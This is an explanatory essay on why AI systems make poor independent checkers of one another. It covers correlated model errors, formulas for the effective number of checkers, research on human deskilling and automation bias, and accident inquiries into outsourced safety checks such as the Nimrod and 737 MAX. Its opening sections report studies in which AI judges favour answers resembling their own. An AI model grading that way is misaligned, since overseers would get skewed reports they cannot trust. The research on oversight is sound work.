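When ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named the wrong pope, a user who checked one against another would have become more confident in the error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how common such agreement is. They used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, against 33% if models picked wrong answers at random, and 42% of the time on Hugging Face, against 13%.

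More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The same held in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Kim and colleagues also used strong models as judges to grade other models' answers without an answer key. Each judge overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it rejected right answers that differed from its own.

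Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from the problem that accurate models agree a lot simply by being right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, which makes 82% agreement by chance. An existing measure, called error consistency, counts only the agreement beyond that:

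similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. A similarity of zero means they agree no more often than chance. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to include each model's confidence in each option.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families judge answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% versus 41%). They also found that models'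 mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Forecasts provide a harder test, because nobody knew the answers when the questions were written. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model gave a probability, and Spiro defined its error as that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. It was about the same after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. For comparison, Spiro cites estimates from earlier research of 0.1 to 0.3 for the correlation between human forecasters.

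That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. If two forecasters knew nothing and answered 50% to every question, both would miss by 50 percentage points in the same direction on each one. Their errors would have a correlation of 1, though they shared no mistaken belief. Some of the 0.77 must arise in this way, since every model's error includes the same unpredictable outcome. Spiro didn't measure the human figure on these questions, and it is comparable only if the earlier researchers calculated it in the same way.

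Multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness when the answer key is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. The review found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. Two models that both answered one of these questions correctly would be recorded as sharing an error. Better models would do this more often, so faulty keys may explain part of the finding that better models make more similar mistakes. Some wrong options also attract more answers than others, from people as well as models. But neither problem easily explains why the Qwen judge ranked its weaker relative above the better Llama model. It seems safe to conclude that AI systems share many more errors than independent checkers would, but 0.77 is too uncertain to use as a general figure.

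These studies also don't cover the models in wide use at the end of 2026. Forum AI's audit doesn't report correlations, but its error rates imply that the correlation between ChatGPT's and Claude's errors can't exceed 0.38. ChatGPT made errors on 9% of prompts and Claude on 41%, so even if Claude was wrong every time ChatGPT was, only Claude was wrong on at least 32% of prompts. ChatGPT should therefore be a useful check on Claude, assuming the judges graded both fairly. Claude may not be a useful check on ChatGPT, because it might have been wrong on every prompt that ChatGPT got wrong. Claude and Grok, with error rates of 41% and 43%, could have made nearly all the same mistakes.

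### What several correlated checkers are worth

Statisticians have a standard way to express what correlation costs. Suppose that n checkers each estimate a number, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. If one checker's errors have variance v, the variance of their average is

(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With m fully independent checkers, it would be v / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent checkers that would do as well:

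effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At Spiro's correlation of 0.77, three models count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent models. Adding more models hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which here is about 1.3. By the same formula, ten people with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 3.6 independent people.

| Number of checkers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.77 |
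|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.3 |

The formula assumes that all the checkers are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, that someone averages their estimates, and that they don't all tend to err in the same direction. If every checker tends to guess too high, averaging doesn't remove that bias, and the combined estimate is less accurate than the table suggests.

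The effective number measures only how much a group improves on one of its own members. If ten people have an effective number of 3.6, their average has 28% of one person's error variance. A single AI system with lower error variance than that will beat their average. But on Spiro's questions, the combined forecast of Metaculus users had about half the squared error of the best model.

Many facts are simply right or wrong, so averaging doesn't apply. If a system and its checker are each wrong at a rate e, the chance that both are wrong is

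e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers and is wrong on 5% of them. Of its 500 errors, an independent checker with the same error rate would miss 25, while a checker whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 with the system's would miss about 391. If the system and the checker were each wrong only once in a thousand answers, the system would make just 10 errors and the correlated checker would miss about 8. That is a similar proportion, but the correlation does little harm because there are so few errors to miss.

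This is the best argument for worrying less about correlation as AI improves, and it is sound where no single error is disastrous and people know that errors are rare. But they can only know that errors are rare by checking a sample against something independent.

The calculation slightly understates the value of AI checkers, because two systems can both be wrong and still disagree. In Kim and colleagues' Helm data, 40% of the shared failures involved different wrong answers. A person who saw the disagreement would know to look further, even though neither answer was right.

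### What makes a checker's mistakes different

Buying the second system from another company helps only a little. Kim and colleagues found that, after adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than two from different companies, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. A panel of AI judges has the same limitation. The Decoder describes a factual accuracy benchmark, FACTS, that averages the scores of several AI judges to avoid bias. Averaging removes the quirks of a single judge but not the mistakes the judges share.

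Giving the checker different evidence should help more. In the council example, a second chatbot that works from the invoices and bank statements is unlikely to repeat the first one's misreading of the budget table. Web search is a weaker form of this remedy. GPT-5 scored 78% on the FACTS questions that allow search and 56% on those that a model must answer from memory, though the two sets contain different questions. But two systems that search the web can find the same bad page. In the EBU audit, Copilot stated that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a 2006 BBC article. Any other system that found the article and overlooked its date would have confirmed the claim.

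Checking by a different method can work even with the same document. A short program that adds up the figures in the council's summary and compares the sum with the budget's total would find the sum £1.8 million too high. The program can't assess claims about roads, and it would miss two errors that cancelled out, but unusual wording doesn't affect it. Proof-checking software is useful to mathematicians for the same reason.

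Some experimental evidence also supports using a weaker checker that knows different things. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, across 12 pairs, and the strong model gained more on tasks where the two differed more. That result is about training, but it suggests that institutions should choose a checker partly for how it differs from the system it checks, not only for its score.

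Human checkers don't necessarily make different mistakes from AI. Spiro measured, subject by subject, how overconfident the models were of a "yes" and how overconfident human forecasters had been before ChatGPT existed, and found a correlation of 0.87. With only five subjects this could be chance, but it would make sense because the models learned from what people wrote. A clerk who checks the roads figure from memory, or against what others have posted online, may share more of the AI's mistakes than a clerk who opens the ledger.

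## Experiments on whether people keep the skill to check

Having a clerk check an AI summary against the ledger is a good safeguard, but only if the clerk still knows how to read a ledger and bothers to do it. AI could weaken this safeguard in three ways. First, an experienced clerk who stops reading ledgers may get worse at it, which is called deskilling. Second, a new clerk who has always had AI summaries may never learn to read ledgers. A recent name for this problem is never-skilling, which The Next Web used as a title. Third, a clerk who can read ledgers may see a plausible figure of £4.2 million in the summary and accept it without checking. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when the available evidence contradicts it.

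A clerk whose checking skills have faded needs practice and a new clerk needs teaching, but neither would help a clerk who isn't checking.

### Losing a skill

The best-known evidence that AI deskills experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) covers four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. From then on, the AI was on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compares these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the AI was introduced.

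The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). They found advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, at almost the same rate as before.

The study is observational because doctors were not randomly assigned to be exposed to AI. All four centres adopted it within three weeks of each other, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the extra patients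 may have had fewer adenomas. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, as would be expected if those high rates were partly luck.

The results with AI switched on give another reason for doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than the 22.4% with it switched off but fewer than the 28.4% before they had any AI. An aid that points out growths should make up for at least some lost skill, so the patients or the workload may have changed too, although the gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could be chance.

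Budzyń and colleagues instead conclude from the same figures that if AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, trials that compare aided with unaided examinations will exaggerate how much AI helps. The unaided examinations in those trials would be worse than they were before the doctors began using AI.

Even if AI caused the drop, three months seems a short time for doctors who average more than 27 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who come to rely on AI are less motivated and focused without it. That looks more like a habit of inattention than a loss of ability, and it might go away faster than lost ability would.

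A follow-up study fits that interpretation. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tracked 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but the lasting gain almost vanished once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations. A modest loss is still possible among the experienced doctors, since their confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%.

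The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection didn't decline, but doctors' skills can change for many reasons over three years. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The evidence justifies a proper trial but isn't enough to conclude that AI deskills doctors.

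### Which skills fade first

Airline pilots have long worked with automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 Boeing 747 pilots fly a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows how to steer) off. Even so, their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact.

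The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer, a skill none of them practised. Nearly all could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it, but many then lost track of where they were or what came next. Four didn't set the final approach course, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error.

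Casner and colleagues didn't test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so they had to infer that the pilots' skills had declined. But all 16 pilots said they had once trained extensively in beacon navigation, and the pattern matches a 1971 experiment in which pilots stopped flying for four months. The pilots in that experiment kept their hand-eye skills but got worse at remembering procedures and recognising abnormal situations.

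Checking a claim depends mostly on the skills that faded. A clerk who hasn't read a set of accounts for years can probably still find the right page and add up a column, but may have lost the habit of asking whether the money for the bypass is on another page. A manager watching the clerk work might not notice the loss.

### Never learning to check

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library none of them had used, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant that could write all the code. The AI group didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person needs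 to check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think the unaided group learned this skill by making more mistakes and fixing them.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, and four who let it write everything averaged 39%. Four who repeatedly asked it to find or confirm faults in their code had the lowest average, 24%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so weaker programmers may have asked for more help. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they would have known a month later.

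*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in a larger set of experiments. The researchers gave people fraction problems with or without a chatbot, then took the chatbot away. In the better-controlled of two such experiments (585 people analyzed), those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who had not. Most of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65%. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. But again people chose how to use the AI, and the test had only three problems and no reward for correct answers. The people without AI had also just worked through 11 similar problems themselves, so part of the gap may be due to practice.

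Trials of AI tutors in real courses last longer and have had conflicting results. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Google's chatbot for about half their lessons over eight weeks. Those classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move an average pupil to the 60th percentile. The confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be very small. Pupils who were already good at mathematics benefited most.

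An earlier trial in high-school mathematics had the opposite result. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports that students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse without it than students who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

AI tools have also helped university students. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors design AI tools and compared classes that got them immediately with classes that waited a term. The tools raised scores on exams that students sat without AI by 0.26 standard deviations at the class level. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the instructors' knowledge of their students, but their trial was too small to show which designs worked.

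A more specific explanation is that AI helps when it adds to a student's effort and hurts when it replaces that effort. In Sierra Leone, teachers set the task and led a discussion afterwards, pupils worked in pairs, and only 5% of conversations were mainly attempts to get the answer. In the fractions experiment, 61% of the people with AI used it mainly to get answers. The explanation also fits the results for the two chatbots that Bastani and colleagues compared, though other differences between these trials could matter.

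Learners may not correct the problem themselves. Knowledge at Wharton describes an experiment in which people learning a game could get help from AI whenever they liked. They told the researchers they knew too much help would hurt their learning, but they used the AI anyway. They were still behind when the researchers tested them again weeks later.

Exam scores are also only indirect evidence about checking. A pupil who learns more mathematics from a chatbot should be better at spotting its mathematical mistakes, but the trials in Sierra Leone and at the 19 universities didn't test that. The Norwegian colonoscopy study had no comparison group that trained without AI. Its less experienced doctors were about 17 months further into the study by the final phase, and might have improved in that time without AI. If using AI kept them from learning skills they would otherwise have gained, the study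 could have missed it.

### Having the skill and not using it

Casner and colleagues also tested what pilots do when a machine is wrong. They secretly made the pilot's own altimeter give false readings, left the other altimeters working, and disabled the system that would have warned of the fault. All 16 pilots said aloud that something was wrong, and 11 checked another instrument. Yet 12 pilots, seven who had checked and all five who hadn't, followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

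The pilots who went off course followed the reading in front of them over everything that contradicted it, including the flight director, so trusting automation too much doesn't fully explain their error. Noticing the conflict achieved little by itself, which is worrying for anyone designing a check on AI. A council employee could likewise remark that £4.2 million looks high, open the budget, and still publish the figure.

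Automation bias can also affect where people look. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reading mammograms became worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support, and another in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI. Suppose an AI system misses 5 growths in 100, and a doctor working alone misses 20. If their misses are unrelated, the two together miss only 1. But if the doctor looks only where the AI has drawn a box, together they miss 5, the same as the AI alone. The doctor's skill is the same in both cases, but letting the AI direct the search makes the doctor's errors more correlated with the AI's.

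### Remedies that researchers have tested

After the Polish study, experts called for regular practice without AI as a remedy for deskilling, The Decoder reported. But the doctors in the study already did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period, and their detection rate fell on those examinations. If AI caused the fall, working unaided about half the time didn't prevent it.

The kind of practice matters too. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on, so they worked the controls while a machine determined where to steer. Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough even to maintain the skill of scanning instruments, and they recommend practising navigation and fault-finding more often. The equivalent for a clerk would be working out from the accounts what a summary should contain, instead of checking off figures the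 AI has chosen.

Practice without AI is also hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After explicit warnings, about 25% still did, so the researchers moved to another recruitment platform and watched screen recordings. An employer who only tells staff to practise without AI should expect a similar share to use it anyway.

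Supervised tests give people a reason to comply with limits on AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 on a practice site that doesn't enforce any such limits. The study examines AI's effects using a pattern found in some practice records, and programmers whose records showed more of it tended to improve more slowly. That wasn't true of programmers on the rosters of two elite contests. One explanation is that AI-free qualifying rounds keep out people who use AI to do their practice for them, but the data can't rule out that contestants at that level differ in other ways.

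Another proposed remedy is to make people form a judgement before they see the AI's. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports the closest test, in which 334 students studied economics material for an exam. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, but students who could use it throughout did significantly better than those who first had to read alone. The study session lasted only 25 minutes, so the delay may simply have deprived students of useful help. Still, the result is evidence against a general rule that people learn more if they have to struggle first.

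It matters less when the aim is to check the AI. If a doctor writes down a diagnosis before seeing the system's, the system can't have influenced it, and a disagreement is evidence that one of them is wrong. If the doctor sees the system's answer first, agreement may not be evidence that the answer is right. This holds even if the doctor learns nothing from the exercise.

Planted errors, which supervisors insert to see whether checkers catch them, have a less encouraging record as training. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings at their airlines, but they did no better than the others on any of the three simulator faults. Casner and colleagues suggest this is because airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which doesn't prepare pilots for others. With so few pilots, the comparison could have missed a real benefit, but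 it is still a good reason to vary the planted errors.

Planted errors are more promising as a way to measure how well checking works. Suppose a newspaper plants 20 errors in AI drafts and its checkers catch 12, or 60%. If they also catch 30 real errors, the drafts probably contained about 50, and 20 got through. With only 20 planted errors, though, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so between 7 and 53 real errors may have got through. The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. But without some test of this kind, the newspaper can't tell whether a week with few errors caught means accurate drafts or inattentive checkers.

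Teachers can change the kind of work they assign to people who are still learning. *What's Old Is New* (2026) reports that students in a university probability course learned more from small-group tutorials than from ordinary written homework. Some of the gain may have come from extra study time, because students in the comparison group could skip their weekly problem sessions.

### From individuals to institutions

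*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) identifies the main obstacle to applying these results more widely. Controlled experiments can measure whether people learn, but only on a small scale. Data from AI products cover enormous numbers of people but don't show what those people could do without AI. An institution could collect some of this missing information by testing its own staff without AI every year.

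An institution can also withstand some loss of skill better than an individual can. Suppose ten people read a document that contains an error, and each independently has a 20% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one notices is 89%. If AI cuts each person's chance by a fifth, about the relative drop in the Polish study, the chance that at least one notices falls only to 83%. But if the institution also uses only three readers, it falls to 41%. Even if their skills were intact, at least one of the three would notice only 49% of the time.

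On these invented numbers, losing readers does far more damage than losing skill. The calculation also overstates how well the larger group would do, because ten people who have all become less careful after reading the same AI summary no longer have independent chances of noticing an error. Experiments on individuals can't show how many readers an institution will keep once AI makes most of them look unnecessary. That depends on budgets, on whether junior posts still exist where people can learn the work, and on whether anyone in charge understands why the readers were there.

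## Accident inquiries: aviation authorities that relied on manufacturers' checks

Long before AI, aviation authorities had to decide how many checkers to keep. An aircraft's manufacturer has the drawings, the test results and most of the engineers who understand them, so a government has good reason to ask it whether the aircraft is safe. But the government's own staff still need to be able to judge the answer. Inquiries into the losses of a British Nimrod in 2006, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, and the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 describe how that ability failed.

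### What the Nimrod safety case missed

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had ignited on a hot-air pipe inside the fuselage, most likely after overflowing during air-to-air refuelling. Predecessors of the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had fitted the pipe in about 1969 and the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, careful work on the aircraft's safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the loss.

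A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe for a given use in a given environment. Ministry of Defence (MOD) rules required one for military aircraft from September 2002. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the MOD's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the work "entirely outsourced". That overstates the MOD's outsourcing, which matters because MOD staff made the last mistake.

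The MOD had meanwhile been losing people who could judge such work. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, traces the losses to a defence review in 1998. After that review, the organisation that supported aircraft in service had to cut the cost of its output by 20% in about five years. The MOD abolished the post of Chief Engineer RAF, gave up full airworthiness audits and moved work from uniformed staff to industry. The Inspectorate of Flight Safety also disappeared. The Inspectorate's review team had warned in 1998 that the Nimrod force had too few people and declining experience, but notes of a meeting that September describe the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

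After the crash, Britain set up a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. Its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists errors in the Nimrod safety case, several of which concerned the part of the aircraft where the fire started.

| Claim in the safety case | Condition of the real aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The hot-air pipe was in use only while the engines were starting | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
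| Insulation kept the surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some sections had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

People at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, could have corrected much of this. A mechanic could have looked for the fire extinguisher, aircrew knew when the pipe was hot, and the maintenance records listed the leaks. But nobody at Kinloss had helped to write the safety case, and few people there knew it existed. People could read all of it at only one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton.

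BAE responded to the inquiry that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Some doubt is reasonable, since most of the wreckage disappeared. However, British and American accident investigators confirmed the main conclusions of the RAF's board of inquiry, and the safety case was wrong about the aircraft whatever started the fire.

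### Why the second check added little

BAE left 40% of the hazards it had identified "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Both groups included the risk of fire from the hot-air pipe. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE's representatives gave the impression that they had finished the job, and the inquiry found that they deliberately kept quiet about how many hazards were still open or unclassified.

Anyone who read the reports could have seen the gaps. The MOD's project team put a fairly junior person in charge of the task and didn't read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed employee to the critical meeting and later approved BAE's work without reading any of the reports. The project team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated the pipe fire "Tolerable".

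Officially, three organisations had examined the hazard. But a checker who approves a report without reading it also approves any errors in it, so QinetiQ's check had almost no independence from BAE's, even though QinetiQ was a separate company with its own engineers.

The three also believed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was real evidence of safety, but it came from a younger fleet that had spent most of its first two decades without the permanent refuelling equipment. Because they already believed the aircraft was safe, they had little reason to read hundreds of pages looking for a mistake.

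QinetiQ's sources of income may also have mattered. The Register (2007) quotes National Audit Office figures showing that the MOD supplied some 57% of QinetiQ's revenue in 2006, mostly without competition. QinetiQ therefore had more reason to please the MOD than to please BAE. This could have improved safety if the MOD had been demanding, but its project team wanted the safety case finished and couldn't tell, or didn't ask, whether the advice was any good. The National Audit Office told the MOD in *The privatisation of QinetiQ* to act as an "intelligent customer" if it wanted the savings it expected from the company. Doing so would also have helped the MOD get useful safety advice.

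### Paper assurance

Paper assurance is a check that produces a document about safety without anyone finding out whether the system is safe. Haddon-Cave called it "paper safety" and found it in military safety cases generally. Outside consultants wrote long reports about aircraft they might never have seen, partly because the length helped justify their fees. Auditors then checked whether the consultants had followed the right process. The Nimrod's managers signed off its safety case during a PowerPoint presentation.

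The problem also occurred outside the military. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash had heard similar complaints, including from a former railway inspector who said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Certificates for building products have also falsely reassured people.

A check that exists only on paper can be worse than no check. The Nimrod's safety case listed a fire suppression system that didn't exist, which gave a reader a reason to stop worrying. If the document had left out fire suppression, a reader might have asked about it. A council that publishes a "verified" budget summary takes the same risk if the verifier only confirmed that the summary had all the right headings.

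*The Nimrod Review* recommended keeping safety cases but bringing them in-house, making them short, and giving a major role to the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. It also recommended that the MOD work out what skills it needed to be an intelligent customer. The inquiry's best-known criticism is that the project team "outsourced its thinking", which is narrower than criticising the team for hiring a contractor. BAE had the design records that any competent safety case would have needed.

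Moving the work in-house wouldn't have been enough, because the MOD's own staff also believed the aircraft was safe and rated the fatal hazard as tolerable. An engineer from Kinloss would have been useful mainly for knowing things BAE's analysts didn't, such as how often the couplings leaked.

A language model can write a well-organised safety case in minutes, including a plausible description of a fire suppression system, but someone still has to open the panel and check that the description is accurate.

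### Rebuilding a regulator

The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) opened on 1 April 2010 with powers over air safety in all three armed services. It rewrote the regulations, began auditing the people who operate and maintain aircraft, and gained its own accident investigators. Named officers, called duty holders, became personally responsible for the risk to life from the aircraft under their command. Each service also appointed a chief air engineer, a post like the one the RAF had lost.

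The government let manufacturers keep writing the initial design safety case, and duty holders take it over once the aircraft is in service. The Review had recommended that the regulator own the safety case, but the MAA audits it instead. This is probably better, because a regulator that owned the safety case would be checking its own work.

Outside auditors first examined the new regulator in 2012. In *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, the MAA External Audit Panel judged most of the recommendations complete and found that duty holders recognised the MAA's independence. But the MAA had never filled all its posts. The panel also didn't establish whether the MOD's buyers had become effective intelligent customers. That question was central to the Nimrod failure but outside the MAA's remit.

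AIN's *Teething Troubles Beset New UK Military Air Safety Regime* (2014) reports that the stricter new rules contributed to delays in bringing a tanker, a drone and a surveillance aircraft into service, and that industry managers complained privately. The MAA also kept up pressure on smaller organisations. Chivers (2015), in *MAA Advisory Letter*, criticised the RAF's glider organisation for slow progress towards approval after 21 months of work with the MAA.

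The next full account is from the MAA External Audit Panel (2017), whose nine members included French and German military regulators and British civilian regulators. The panel spent a week interviewing MAA staff and people the MAA regulates, and called the MAA "a respected and largely effective regulatory body". Every duty holder the panel spoke to said they would feel vulnerable without it.

The panel also found that 34 of the MAA's 218 posts were empty. Military staff stayed for 15 months to two years, and those who oversaw the organisations that manage airworthiness typically needed 12 months to become fully qualified. An officer in one of those posts might be fully qualified for only three to twelve months before moving on.

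The MAA External Audit Panel concluded that the MAA sometimes assumed compliance because it had no data to the contrary, a sign that paper assurance had begun to return. MAA staff knew of serious problems with the management of the Sentry, a radar surveillance aircraft, and with the engines of the Tutor, a training aircraft. Yet months later, the database meant to direct their audits still showed both as green. The panel compared the Sentry problem to the situation before the Nimrod crash. The panel also asked for proof that one airfield met international requirements, and nobody could say where to find it.

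Some of the people the MAA regulated had also started relying on it to catch whatever they missed. A good outside check can weaken the checks before it in this way, much as relying on BAE had weakened the MOD's own checks.

The MAA's analysts had about 13,000 safety reports a year, or 50 each working day, which was too many to read closely enough to find patterns. The panel recommended using AI methods to search the reports automatically, which should help if people also sample the reports that the search doesn't return.

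The MAA is now part of the Defence Safety Authority, which regulates safety across the armed forces. In the reorganisation, the MAA lost some of its specialists and its three-star head, a rank that the Review had specifically recommended. The staff shortage has persisted. It was one of the two greatest concerns in the Authority's *DSA annual assurance report* (2023), and the *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026) calls it the most significant constraint on improvement. The 2026 report also describes what amounts to paper assurance, a tendency across the armed forces to mistake governance activity for control of risk.

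The same report rates the RAF's command "moderate" for safety and the Army's and Navy's "limited". During the year, the MAA halted all crewed flying at one unit. That power is an improvement on 1998, when reviewers could only write a warning, which the MOD ignored. It is less certain that the MAA will notice problems in time, because that depends on experienced people it has struggled to hire and keep.

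### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, delegates certification more formally. It authorises a unit of Boeing employees to act on its behalf. FAA (2026) describes the unit as an independent group within the company. Boeing pays these employees, but they represent the FAA when they do certification work. They help approve new designs and can issue the airworthiness certificate that each aircraft needs at the end of production.

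A design flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX let new flight-control software, called MCAS, push the plane's nose down on the reading of a single sensor. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The panel also asked the FAA to review whether the office that oversaw Boeing had enough experienced engineers.

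Expertise inside Boeing didn't make up for this. A 2020 investigation by the House of Representatives' transportation committee found that some Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known of safety concerns and hadn't passed them on. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived undue pressure. Unlike the Nimrod's checkers, who hadn't read the reports, some of Boeing's understood the problem, but their employer had an interest in their silence.

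The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. The MAX's flawed software was part of its approved design, so an FAA inspector comparing a finished aircraft with that design would not catch the flaw. Congress addressed design approval separately in a December 2020 law that required the FAA to approve the company employees who represent it and prohibited companies from interfering with them.

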